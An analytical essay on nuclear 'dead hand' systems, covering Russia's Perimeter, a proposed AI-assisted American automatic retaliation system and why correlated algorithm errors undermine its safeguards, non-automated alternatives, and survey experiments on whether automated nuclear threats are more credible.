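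The risk from asteroids depends on where the sensors are. The area within 100 km of Moscow is about one part in 16,000 of the Earth's surface, so an asteroid should explode above it with a force of at least a kiloton roughly once in 2,000 years. The Soviet Union covered about 4% of the surface, which gives one such explosion every three years. If leaders switched the system on for one month in every ten years, an explosion over the country would coincide with one of those months about once in 350 years. The risk is probably minor, because most of these explosions happen too high up to register as a nuclear attack on ground instruments, and communications would have to fail at the same time.

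A terrorist's nuclear bomb is a greater danger, and it could mislead any dead hand. Barrett imagines one exploding near Washington and another near Moscow two minutes later, during a crisis in which cyberattacks have already disrupted Russian communications. The officer in the bunker feels the Moscow explosion, finds the links to headquarters dead and does not know that a bomb also exploded near Washington. He has an hour to decide whether to launch at the United States. An attack by a third country such as China could look the same from inside the bunker.

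In these cases the two machine checks provide less protection than they seem to. A bomb in Moscow could both cause the explosion and cut the General Staff's lines, leaving only the officer to catch the mistake. An asteroid over Siberia would not cut those lines, so the second check would prevent the error.

Barrett adds that Perimeter's isolation from the internet would not keep out a virus on a removable drive, which is how one reached classified American military computers in 2008. Barrett also suggests that the United States consider not developing weapons that seem designed to disable Russian command electronics, because an officer who knew about them might mistake any breakdown for the start of an attack.

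Nobody knows how the officer would behave. Thompson suggested to Yarynich that a soldier alone with a checklist, who believes his country has just been destroyed, would surely launch. Yarynich stressed that the crew were permitted, but not required, to launch. When asked what he would do himself, he replied that he could not say.

### Its condition today

According to missilery.info, Russia took the original silo-based command rockets off duty in June 1995 under the START I arms treaty, and newer systems took over their job. Some Russian accounts treat this as the end of Perimeter, but it may have been only a change of rocket. Blair had written two years earlier that some command rockets were on mobile SS-25 launchers, which the loss of the SS-17 silos would not have affected.

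Later statements suggest the system survived. In 2009 Yarynich said Russia was continually upgrading it, while Podvig thought it had become "just another cog in the machine". Yesin said in 2018 that it was functioning and had even been improved. This is the most direct statement by a senior Russian officer, but he had left his post more than 20 years earlier, and he did not mention sensors or say who would make the decision. In November 2020 President Putin told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control however modern it already was. The Moscow Times (2020) reported this alongside the old description of a system that launches automatically, but the remarks it quoted did not refer to Perimeter.

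There is better information about Russia's warning satellites, which affect how much the country needs a system like this. *Early warning* (2026), a page on Podvig's website *Russian strategic nuclear forces*, says that four satellites might have been working in January 2026. Four could watch all the likely launch areas, but reliable detection would probably take ten. Even this count is uncertain. A headline in the site's *Blog archive* described the satellites as "not in good shape" on 28 December 2025, and another said four days later that they "may not be dead yet".

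Poor satellites make launch on warning harder to rely on, which gives Russia more reason to keep a system that waits for explosions. They also make it harder for its leaders to be sure in a crisis that no attack is under way, which gives them more reason to switch that system on. No public source shows whether Russia has ever switched it on outside an exercise, or whether it has added any AI to the system's sensors or rules.

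## The proposal for an American dead hand and its alternatives

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who had designed courses on nuclear command for the US Air Force, suggested that the United States might need its own version of Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliation without leaders. Air University has since republished their article, "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'". About five years later they described their design in more detail in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published by War on the Rocks. *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, a 2025 Politico article reprinted by Kritik Bakış, describes an American dead hand as under discussion "if only by a minority".

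### Four options

Lowther and McGiffin worry that faster and stealthier missiles leave a president too little time, a problem they call attack-time compression. Their 2019 article lists four ways to respond. The United States could build forces that can absorb a first strike and still retaliate, for instance by moving land-based missiles onto roads and railways. It could improve its intelligence and strike first when an enemy seems about to attack. It could place nuclear missiles close to its enemies' borders, so that they face the same time pressure and agree to arms control. Or it could build a command system based on AI.

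They see drawbacks in all four options, and object to the first mainly because it means accepting the deaths of many Americans before the country responds. But an AI system would not avoid those deaths, because missiles launched in retaliation do not stop warheads already on their way. A faster launch could save the missiles in American silos, and might destroy some weapons the enemy had held back. Only deterring the attack could save the cities, and a secure second strike also does that. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies military technology, told Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, that a country sure of its second strike can probably tolerate some loss of warning time.

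A faster computer also does not help against an attack that no sensor has detected. Lowther and McGiffin's list of new dangers includes cruise missiles that fly low to avoid radar. A machine could respond to such an attack only after the first explosions, but the automatic system they describe reacts to incoming weapons.

### How the system would work

After an election, in peacetime, the president would review a range of possible first strikes with advisers and choose a response to each. Staff would enter these choices into the system, which would have two modes.

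In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster than today's equipment does. Once the president was conferring with advisers, it would also display the response closest to the president's earlier choice, but the president would still decide.

In automatic mode, the system would detect incoming weapons, match the attack to the closest response the president had chosen, and authorise that response itself. Lowther and McGiffin imagine a president switching from manual to automatic during a nuclear crisis and telling the enemy, in the hope that it would hold back.

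The best part of Lowther and McGiffin's case is that automatic retaliation would let a president decide in advance. A choice made calmly, after hours of discussion with advisers, would probably be better than one made during an attack. At present a president would have to decide in under ten minutes, possibly while on the way to a bunker or an aircraft, and without practice, because presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises. Lowther and McGiffin suggest that presidents start joining them, which would be worth doing even if nobody built the automatic system.

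They also limit what AI would do. They take as their model a Naval Postgraduate School design for uncrewed ships, in which people work out scenarios and decisions in advance and AI only helps to interpret sensor data. They oppose using a general AI. Several algorithms of different designs would carry out each task, and all would have to agree before the system passed the data on. If the algorithms disagreed, a person would step in.

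Lowther and McGiffin compare this rule to the psychologist James Reason's picture of safety measures as slices of Swiss cheese. The holes in each slice are in different places, so a stack of slices lets nothing through. They add that the United States has had about three dozen accidents with nuclear weapons since 1950, and that redundant safety features kept every one of them from causing a nuclear explosion. That record is impressive, but those features only had to prevent unwanted explosions, which is easier than telling the right moment to launch from the wrong one, as an automatic launcher must.

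### Has the president already decided?

Lowther and McGiffin say that their system gives AI no authority to decide, because the president has already chosen the response. This argument has some merit, since the machine could not create new targets or war aims, and a leader who chooses a response in advance is making a decision, much as someone who writes a will decides who inherits.

But the machine would still have to determine whether an attack was under way, who had launched it and which scenario it resembled. The well-known false alarms were mistakes about whether an attack was under way. If the machine mistook reflected sunlight for a Russian attack and launched the response a president had approved for one, its mistake would start the war, no matter who had picked the targets.

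The 2019 wording was also looser. The system would choose the response itself, based on "its own assessment of the inbound threat," but only from options approved beforehand, so the two articles may describe the same design. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, writes that nobody has seriously proposed entrusting a computer with the decision to launch. That fits Lowther and McGiffin's proposal only if the president's peacetime choice counts as the decision, because in automatic mode nobody would have to act between the sensors' report and the launch order.

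Despite the shared name "dead hand", the proposed American system also differs from Perimeter in what would trigger a launch. According to the fullest account, Perimeter required a nuclear explosion, a loss of contact with the General Staff and a decision by officers in a bunker. As Field pointed out, the American system would not necessarily wait for an explosion. It could also fire while the president was alive and well. In automatic mode it would launch on warning, so the doubts about false alarms apply to it in full.

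### When the algorithms make the same mistake

The agreement rule is the design's main protection against false alarms. Suppose that three algorithms each mistake a harmless event for an attack 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three err together on one harmless event in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). But if something they share, such as corrupted data, misleads all three on one event in 1,000, they err together about a thousand times as often.

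In the table, each algorithm has a total error rate of 1% in both columns.

| Algorithms that must agree | All wrong, if errors are independent | All wrong, with a shared cause on 1 event in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1,000 |

With a shared cause, the second algorithm helps a good deal and the rest add almost nothing.

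These odds apply to each event the system has to judge, and there could be many. Hart and Goldwater's figures imply about 100 conferences a year on detections that might threaten North America. If the system judged that many events, three independent algorithms would wrongly agree on an attack about once in 10,000 years. With the shared cause, they would do so about once in ten years.

Lin gives the false alarm of November 1979 as an example. A realistic training tape contains all the sensor data that a real attack would produce, so Lin thinks an AI that combined the warning data would almost certainly have reported an attack. An AI connected directly to the satellites and radars would have received no sign of an attack, because they detected nothing that day. But three algorithms that relied on NORAD's processed warnings would all have received the same false attack data, however different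 their designs.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using a problem close to missile warning. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. In a million tests, 23 of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, about ten times as often as they would have if their failures had been independent. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once. Students at both universities had made the same mistakes, such as overlooking one of the two ways three points can form a straight line.

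Programs written by AI have the same problem. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents that wrote the program in three programming languages. Among the 48 programs that passed an entry test, two or more failed on the same test 429 times in a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many agents had used the wrong circle in the same geometrical calculation.

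Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Lowther and McGiffin's rule should do better, because an error gets through only if all the algorithms make it. In both experiments, one wrong figure among 241 outputs counted as a failure, so many failures may not have changed the decision to launch. The rule is worth having, but nobody can calculate its reliability by multiplying the algorithms' error rates.

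Using AI models from different companies may not make their errors independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. The errors of more accurate models coincided more often, even when the models came from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting companies or model families may overstate how diverse a group of models is.

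*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 568 yes-or-no questions. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But a new kind of false alarm would also be a surprise, so the models could all misjudge it in the same way.

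An infrared classifier and a radar classifier would have less in common than two chatbots. Designers would still have to measure how often the two classifiers fail together, which could take centuries because suspected nuclear attacks are so rare.

The rule can also cause problems in a real attack. If each of three algorithms independently misses 1% of attacks, they will disagree in about 3% of attacks, and a person then has to step in. That is sensible in manual mode, but after a decapitation strike there may be nobody to ask, so the designers would have to decide beforehand whether disagreement means launching or doing nothing. If it means doing nothing, an enemy trying to hide its attack would need to fool only one of the three algorithms.

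### Attacks that fit no scenario

In automatic mode the system carries out the response chosen for the closest scenario, so somebody has to define closeness. Suppose the president has chosen one response to 500 Russian missiles aimed at American silos and another to five North Korean missiles aimed at cities. The sensors then report 40 missiles from an unidentified submarine in the Pacific, heading for military bases. This attack is closer to the North Korean scenario in size but to the Russian one in targets, so the formula for weighing those two features would in effect determine which country the United States attacked.

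More scenarios would help. Four possible attackers, four sizes of attack, four kinds of target and three kinds of missile make 192 combinations. A president who spent ten minutes on each would need 32 hours, which is a lot to ask but possible. The list would still leave out two countries attacking together, a missile with a conventional warhead and a launch by a rebel unit. Designers could have the system defer to a person when no scenario matches well, but that person may be dead in the case that most worries Lowther and McGiffin.

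Presidents can also prepare for the wrong situation because they lack a crucial fact. *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) describes how American intelligence photographed the Soviet cargo ship *Aleksandrovsk* in 1962, first loading at a naval base that stored nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, so during the missile crisis American commanders were planning to bomb and invade Cuba without this evidence that warheads had arrived. A response planned in advance that autumn would also have been based on incomplete information. O'Brien uses the case to argue for AI in intelligence analysis, where software might have connected the photographs in time.

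Choices also go out of date. Between a president's first weeks in office and a crisis, a hostile government may fall or an ally may change sides. Requiring the president to review every choice before switching to automatic mode would catch most of these changes, but not those that happen during the crisis. If Moscow called to say that one unit had fired without orders, a president could wait or respond with a smaller strike. In automatic mode, someone would have to believe the call and turn the system off within minutes.

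Lowther and McGiffin also leave open whose choices apply if the president dies and the vice president, who is now president, disagrees with them.

The political scientist Nathan Orlando makes a broader version of this objection in the journal *Survival*. According to RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, a Russian-language report on the article, Orlando accepts that an AI dead hand would have the advantage of certainty, since strikes would go ahead even if part of the command system had failed. But he argues that the classic theorists of deterrence, including Schelling, relied on time, communication and the chance to reconsider, all of which need people.

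### The critics and Lowther's reply

The first article drew mostly hostile responses. O'Brien argued that the threat was not new. Over a long flight, Russia's hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary long-range missile, so leaders have more time to move or issue orders. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo cannot reach Strategic Command in Nebraska. Submarine-launched cruise missiles have threatened Washington for decades. These points are mostly right, although ground radars detect a glider later than an ordinary missile.

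O'Brien's second argument is that the system's data may be false or missing. Before a crisis, an enemy has a strong incentive to feed false information to American sensors, and once fighting starts it may destroy the satellites and networks that carry the real information. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned the AI that plays Go, while conceding that nuclear war offers no chance to learn through repeated play. O'Brien adds that a Go player can always see where the stones are. He admits that people would also struggle with missing data, but a system built to operate without it may do no better than the people it replaces.

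Field's critics were more worried about the people who would work with the system. Horowitz feared that officers would come to trust the machine too much, so that "the Petrov of the future doesn't use his judgment", or that no one would be in Petrov's position at all. Excessive trust is a risk in manual mode too, since a president under extreme pressure may simply accept the response on the screen. In Stars and Stripes (2025), a retired Air Force officer who had commanded a nuclear mission wing called any use of AI in the president's nuclear decision "reckless technological overreach". That seems too sweeping a judgment to apply to a display that shows presidents their earlier decisions along with the alternatives.

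Lowther (2019) replied in October, in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, that critics had turned the article into a straw man. Lowther argued that AI was only one of four options and that the authors had picked a provocative title to attract readers to a neglected subject. The complaint is partly fair, because the first article ends by saying that the choice among the options is not its main concern. But Field thought the authors clearly preferred AI, and their later article, which argues for the system outright, suggests that Field was right.

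Lowther also argued that the limits of AI in 2019 might not last. This argument has held up well, and better than O'Brien's doubts about whether AI could ever do the task. More capable software should handle ambiguous data better, though developers still cannot train it on real nuclear attacks.

In his reply, Lowther wrote that sceptics expect AI to be perfect, but people make mistakes through stress, bias and groupthink. He added that layers of security have prevented disaster so far, and that an AI system would need them too. Lowther is right to compare AI with fallible people, but a false alarm today has to get past both the machines and the people, and automatic mode removes the people. A system that kept every existing layer and added AI would satisfy his argument, and it would be much more like manual mode than automatic mode.

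The proposal also faces a political obstacle. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that publicly proposing to let AI make nuclear decisions would end an elected leader's career. That is probably true of a proposal worded that way, but a president who described the system as Lowther and McGiffin do, as a way of carrying out decisions already made, might have more success.

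### Getting the order through without a machine

To retaliate after a decapitation strike, a state needs weapons that survive, someone with the authority to use them, and a working way to send the order. Governments have found ways to protect each of these while leaving the decision to launch to people.

Submarines at sea protect the weapons they carry, which removes most of the pressure to decide quickly, because a president can wait for the facts without losing those weapons. They do not protect the president, and their crews still need an order, which may have to come from an aircraft trailing a radio antenna several kilometres long. The main risk they add is that a navy might sink one during a conventional war, and its owner might mistake this for the start of a first strike. AI may also make them easier to find. Chris McGuire, the former State Department official who doubts that submarines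 can stay hidden, told ChinaTalk that the United States should still build its next class of them but plan for the possibility that they become vulnerable.

Command posts protect the people who give and pass on orders. The United States has bunkers under mountains in Pennsylvania and Colorado. They can withstand a good deal but cannot move, so an enemy can aim several accurate warheads at each. Aircraft are harder to hit once they are flying. From 1961 to 1990 the Air Force always kept a command aircraft, called Looking Glass, in the air with a general on board. Command aircraft now normally wait on the ground, which is cheaper, but they need some warning to escape. Because people still make the decision, command posts add little risk of a mistaken launch, though an enemy might read a sudden take-off as preparation for war. O'Brien suggests allowing the president's next aircraft to refuel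 in flight, so that a president who reached it could stay in the air several hours longer.

Command rockets can transmit orders to nuclear forces if ground communications are destroyed. Both the Soviet Union and the United States built them. From 1967 to 1991, the United States kept some Minuteman missiles in Missouri that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. Commanders could record an order on the transmitter and have crews launch the missile, which would broadcast the order to American forces as it flew. The risks were that a forged or mistaken order would reach a great many crews at once, and that an enemy could not tell the rocket from an armed missile. The American rockets had no sensors that could launch them, which shows that a state can build the part of Perimeter that transmits the order without automating any of the decision.

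Predelegation is a safeguard in case everyone who could lawfully order retaliation dies. President Eisenhower approved it in the 1950s, and according to Blair, some form of it lasted until at least the mid-1980s. Senior commanders could order retaliation if they had lost contact with the national leaders and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Perimeter's equipment was meant to check for almost the same conditions. Blair called the arrangement America's own doomsday machine, with "less technical gadgetry" and more people who could launch. In 1993 he presumed that it was still in force and wanted the president to revoke it. It is not publicly known whether any of it survives.

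The risk is that more people could use this authority wrongly. If ten commanders had it and each had a one in 10,000 chance of using it wrongly in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about one in 1,000. But a commander can do things that a fixed rule cannot, such as ask who set off the explosion.

Britain combines submarines with instructions written in advance. Each new prime minister writes a letter by hand to the commander of each of the country's four missile submarines, at least one of which is always on patrol. The letter stays sealed in a safe on board. The commander opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government and that nobody with authority is left to give orders. The options reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, using the commander's own judgement and joining an ally's forces. When a prime minister leaves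 office, officials destroy the letters unread.

These letters of last resort are the closest real equivalent to Lowther and McGiffin's idea, because a leader makes the choice in peacetime and somebody else may carry it out after the leader's death. But the letters are safer. A hidden submarine can spend hours or days finding out whether Britain still exists, so its commander does not need to match an attack to a scenario while missiles are in the air. The prime minister also gives one general instruction instead of hundreds of specific ones, and may secretly decide against retaliation, while an enemy still has to assume that Britain will retaliate.

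The letters have risks of their own. A commander who lost contact for some harmless reason could wrongly conclude that the country was gone. British crews also need no code from London to fire, so the system depends on their discipline. And a letter may be several years old when someone reads it. O'Brien mentions similar letters as an option for the United States, though they would suit only its submarines, since silos may not survive long enough for anyone to wait.

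Several weak backups can add up to a strong deterrent. In the earlier example, where retaliation would do 100 times as much damage as the attacker could gain, a 1% chance of retaliation was enough to deter. Suppose there is a 90% chance that enough weapons survive, and four separate ways to get an order to them, each with a 10% chance of working after an attack. The chance that at least one works is 34%, so the overall chance of retaliation is 31%.

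These routes can fail together, just as algorithms can. But if there were a 50% chance that one cyberattack would disable all four, the chance of retaliation would still be about 15%. Shared failures do much less harm here than to the agreement rule, because deterrence can work with a fairly small chance of retaliation, while an automatic launcher is acceptable only if its chance of a false launch is tiny.

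### Why Russia has more reason to automate

McGuire sees little benefit in automating the American decision, largely because the United States already has submarines, airborne command posts and a line of succession, and could add more ways to transmit a launch order. McGuire also told ChinaTalk that Russia has its system, Perimeter, for reasons other than a perceived massive strategic advantage. One country's automatic retaliation does not cancel another's, so Perimeter's existence is no reason for the United States to copy it.

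Russia's position is weaker. It relies more on land-based missiles, its warning satellites are in poor condition, and its planners have long feared an attack on Moscow. McGuire's explanation, that Russian leaders distrust their own forces, fits the history less well. Yarynich said the Soviet high command rejected the fully automatic designs and left the final decision to officers in a bunker, which would be an odd choice if Soviet leaders had mainly distrusted their officers.

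AI Frontiers makes the opposite argument, that authoritarian leaders are even less willing than elected ones to delegate important decisions to people or machines. That is a good reason to expect them to avoid a machine that launches on warning, but a weaker reason to expect them to avoid a dead hand, which takes over only once they are gone.

So Russia has more reason than the United States to want a system that can retaliate without its leaders. It already has one, which relies on command rockets and a protected crew. Replacing that crew with software would help only if the officers were likely to refuse a justified order.

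The American case could change if submarines became easy to find. Even then, a dead hand might have few weapons left to fire, and the United States would be under pressure to launch on warning, which is what Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode is designed to do. Their first option, moving land-based missiles onto roads and railways, would address the problem more directly and still let a president wait to find out whether the attack was real.

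## Automatic launch as a way to make threats believable

A state might also automate its launch decision to make an enemy believe a threat that would otherwise sound like a bluff, which has little to do with surviving a first strike. Suppose Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, and threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervenes. The United States, Britain and France could retaliate in kind, so a Russian leader who carried out the threat would risk Russia's destruction for the sake of Estonia. NATO's leaders know this and may not believe him. They might be less sure he was bluffing if a computer would launch the weapons whatever he thought at the time.

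### Why nuclear threats are hard to believe

The economists Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) describe a threat as a rule for responding to the other side in a way that hurts both sides. The side making the threat avoids that harm if the threat works, but if it fails, that side must choose between carrying it out and backing down. By then, carrying it out may achieve nothing.

Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter published in 1966, that nobody doubted the United States would defend California, but some French people doubted it would fight for France. A threat to fight for one's own territory is usually believable without any effort, but a threat to start a nuclear war over someone else's is harder to believe. This is why the Estonian case is hard for Russia as well as for NATO.

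Some historical evidence supports this reasoning. Using statistics and case studies, the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found little evidence that nuclear weapons help a state achieve aims beyond self-defence. In 1999, for example, Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, apparently hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept its gains. India fought back, and Pakistan did not keep the territory.

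### The game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers, A and B, head straight for each other, and the first to swerve loses. In this invented version, the loser gets −1 point, the winner gets 1, and each driver gets −100 if they crash. The first number in each cell is A's score and the second is B's.

| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A drives on | 1, −1 | −100, −100 |

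Each driver wants to do the opposite of the other. Let q be the chance B gives to A driving on. Swerving is then worth −q to B, and driving on is worth (1 − q) − 100q, or 1 − 101q. Swerving is better for B whenever q is above 1%.

Now suppose A pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out the window where B can see it. A can no longer swerve, so q is 100%, and B has to choose between −1 and −100. B swerves and A wins. Giving up the option to swerve helped A only because B saw it happen and could still react.

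If both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash. Let r be the chance that B throws out his wheel at the same moment as A. Throwing out the wheel is worth 1 − 101r to A, and keeping it is worth −r, assuming that two drivers who can both still steer will both swerve. So A should throw out the wheel only if r is below 1%. The calculation is the same as before because the race to commit is itself a game of chicken, played earlier. A driver who sees that the other has already thrown out his wheel should keep his own.

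### Giving up the choice without a machine

Schelling thought that a state often has to put itself in a position where it can't back down. An army that burns the bridge behind it has to fight, so an enemy who was counting on it to run has to reconsider. Schelling borrowed the term "last clear chance" from accident law to describe the last moment when someone can still prevent a collision. The side that leaves this chance to its opponent often has the advantage.

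His main example was West Berlin. The roughly 12,000 Allied troops stationed there, 7,000 of them American, could not have stopped the Soviet army, but the United States could hardly have ignored their deaths. Their presence left the Soviet Union to decide whether to start a war.

Laws and standing orders can do something similar. A 1949 Norwegian directive required officers to mobilise after an armed attack even if the government gave no order, and to treat any order to stop as false. Some French commentators proposed putting their country's nuclear force legally beyond civilian control.

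Politicians have also said that they would have no choice but to launch. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically". His colleagues around the table repeated the word "automatically". Schelling suspected that Khrushchev may not have had any missiles that could reach Washington. The Western garrison was still in Berlin in 1966, when Schelling wrote about the threat.

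Schelling thought a state would not be crazy to make its threat automatic, if it really could, provided that the other side understood the arrangement and was in control of its own actions. But he doubted that anyone would believe the threat was automatic. "Just saying so won't do it," in his words, because the Soviet Union would expect the Americans to think again at the last moment.

### The Estonia experiments

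In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that a computer could overcome this doubt. States have other ways to raise the risk of nuclear use, such as putting weapons on high alert or giving launch authority to junior officers, but a person still has to decide to fire. A computer follows its rule even if the result is suicidal, unless its designers program it not to. The paper, the final version of a study first released in 2025, reports three survey experiments in Britain.

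Schwartz and Horowitz compared three kinds of threat in a scenario set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin is still in power, and Russia has invaded Estonia. In the ambiguous threat, Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces, but does not mention nuclear weapons. In the explicit threat, he says Russia will respond to the first sign of such an attack by launching at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries. The automated threat is the same, except that Russia's AI systems will launch the weapon by themselves if its early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In the explicit and automated versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is on.

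Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, which measured whether they believed the threat. They also said whether Britain should join NATO in crossing it, which measured whether the threat worked. Finally, they estimated how likely Russia was to use nuclear weapons by mistake even if NATO held back.

In the first survey, people in the automated group read that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz later thought this wording might favour their theory, since a real system could well include an override. They removed it from the second survey, along with the matching sentence that gave Putin the final decision in the explicit version. This made the two threats more alike and any difference in their effects harder to find. The MPs read the second survey's wording. Because there were only 117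 of them, each read both versions, in random order, whereas members of the public read only one.

The table compares the automated threat with the explicit one.

| | First public survey | Second public survey | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | About 39% for both threats |
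| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No significant difference | 9 points lower |
| Expected chance of nuclear use by mistake | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first survey, 20% of people strongly opposed crossing the line after an automated threat, compared with 10.9% after an explicit one. Overall support for crossing it stayed between 42% and 47%. Both threats were more believable and more effective than the ambiguous warning, so much of an automated threat's effect comes simply from mentioning nuclear weapons.

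Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automation to backfire by making people more afraid of Russia, more supportive of military spending and less willing to give up Britain's own nuclear weapons. Automation had no significant effect on any of these attitudes. They think nuclear threats alarmed people even without automation, which left little room for it to shift these attitudes further.

In August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz summarised the research in War on the Rocks. They wrote that the public was over 13 points more likely to expect a nuclear launch when the threat was automated. The paper gives 12.3 points for this in the first survey and uses "over thirteen" for the rise in expected accidents. They may have confused the two results, or they may be quoting the second survey, since they mention more than 1,000 members of the public and the paper's main text gives no figure for that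 survey. The difference is too small to matter, and the nine-point figure for MPs is the same in the article and the paper. However, the article also says without qualification that automation made the threats "more credible and effective", and only much further down does it mention that MPs did not find them more credible.

### Why did the MPs back down?

Oddly, MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat, even though they thought nuclear use was about equally likely under both.

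Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. One is that MPs were less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved, partly because nobody can bargain with it, and so chose the safer course. This explanation requires MPs to dislike uncertainty for its own sake. An MP who puts the chance between 35% and 43% and one who puts it between 5% and 73% may both have a best guess of 39%, and they should make the same choice if they consider only expected losses. People often do dislike uncertainty for its own sake, so the explanation is plausible, but the survey did not measure how sure the MPs were.

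The other explanation is that an unprecedented machine would give MPs a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. If so, an automated threat could work even on politicians who don't believe it would be carried out.

The nine-point difference could also be chance. It is a net change of about ten or eleven MPs out of 117. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 50, but the study compared the two threats on three questions. If the three comparisons were independent, at least one would produce such a result by chance about 6% of the time. The prediction was on record before the survey, which counts in its favour, but the second public survey, with nine times as many people, found no significant effect on the same question.

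### Fear of accidents can weaken a threat

The accident result is more of a problem for the theory than Schwartz and Horowitz allow. They suggest that fear of an accident could make a target more likely to back down. But a threat works by making defiance more dangerous than compliance. Let p be the chance of a nuclear attack if NATO crosses the line, a the chance if it does not, D the damage from an attack and B the cost of backing down. NATO should back down if

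(p − a) × D > B

In the first survey, automation raised people's average estimate of p by about 12 points and of a by about 13. Because the gap between them did not grow, the respondents' own estimates implied that backing down would reduce the risk no more against a machine than against Putin. Somewhat more of them still wanted to back down when facing the machine.

They may have been thinking less about the numbers than about the general horror of the situation. Or they may have hoped that backing down would end the crisis and get the machine switched off, which would also reduce the risk of an accident. But a government's advisers would probably notice that if a launcher might fire anyway, there is a case for destroying it or ending the war quickly, and the threatener wants neither.

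### What survey answers say about a real crisis

Surveys are a reasonable way to study automated nuclear threats, because no state is known to have used one of this kind and nobody can run a real experiment. The scenario is also somewhat plausible. American intelligence agencies at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50% if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed, and the Biden administration ran a simulation in which Moscow demanded an end to all Western military aid.

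The percentages are hard to take literally, though. The MPs put the chance of a nuclear attack at about 39%, and Putin's stated targets included Britain. A cabinet that really believed this would do little else but try to prevent it, but survey respondents don't have to act on their estimates. The differences between the groups probably mean more than the levels, though Schwartz and Horowitz themselves call those differences modest.

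It also matters who gave these answers. In a crisis the prime minister would decide, with intelligence reports, military advice and calls from other NATO leaders, and most MPs know little about nuclear strategy. Public opinion may still count. *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025), from the Peace Research Center Prague, describes an experiment on British parliamentarians and on American and British government employees that varied the level of public support for a nuclear strike. Higher support made respondents more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none, and made other countries' nuclear threats seem more credible to them. A frightened public could therefore plausibly make it easier for a government to back down, but this is an inference from one survey to another, and the experiment was about using nuclear weapons,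 not giving in to nuclear threats.

Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 paired experiments that found elites and the public generally respond the same way. Their own results are a partial exception, since the public found automated threats more believable and MPs did not.

The surveys measure only the threatener's possible gain, not the risk of a mistaken launch. In the scenario, Putin would change the minds of nine in every hundred MPs. The machine would be watching for NATO missiles and aircraft during a war on NATO's border, where both would be moving every day. If it gave a false alarm on one day in 100, the crisis rate used earlier for illustration, the chance of a mistaken launch during a 30-day standoff would be 26%. At one day in 10,000, it would be 0.3%.

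### Showing that the machine exists

In the game of chicken, driver B sees driver A throw the steering wheel out of the car. In the experiments, respondents were given similar proof: they were told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. A state making this threat in reality would have to convince its enemy that the system was on, and this looks like the weakest part of the idea.

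The obvious way for a state to prove that its launch system is automatic is to show the enemy the program. Schwartz and Horowitz think states are very unlikely to do this, because an enemy could search the source code for a weakness. For example, code that showed which sensor readings trigger a launch would also show how to stay below the threshold. The program would also be weak proof, because the enemy could read every line and still not know whether it was the one running or whether anyone had connected it to a missile.

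*Delegating Destruction* suggests some kind of demonstration, and a public test would avoid giving away the code. A test can show that a computer can launch a missile without help, but not that the system is on today or that nobody can stop it. When the Soviet Union tested a command rocket in November 1984, American sensors tracked the launches but could not show who or what had decided to launch.

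Proving that there is no override is harder still, because the owner has good reason to keep one. A leader who could switch the machine off could still back down, so NATO could send its aircraft and wait for him to do so. Schelling's Soviet planners expected the Americans to find a way to give them one more chance, so they would have looked for an override.

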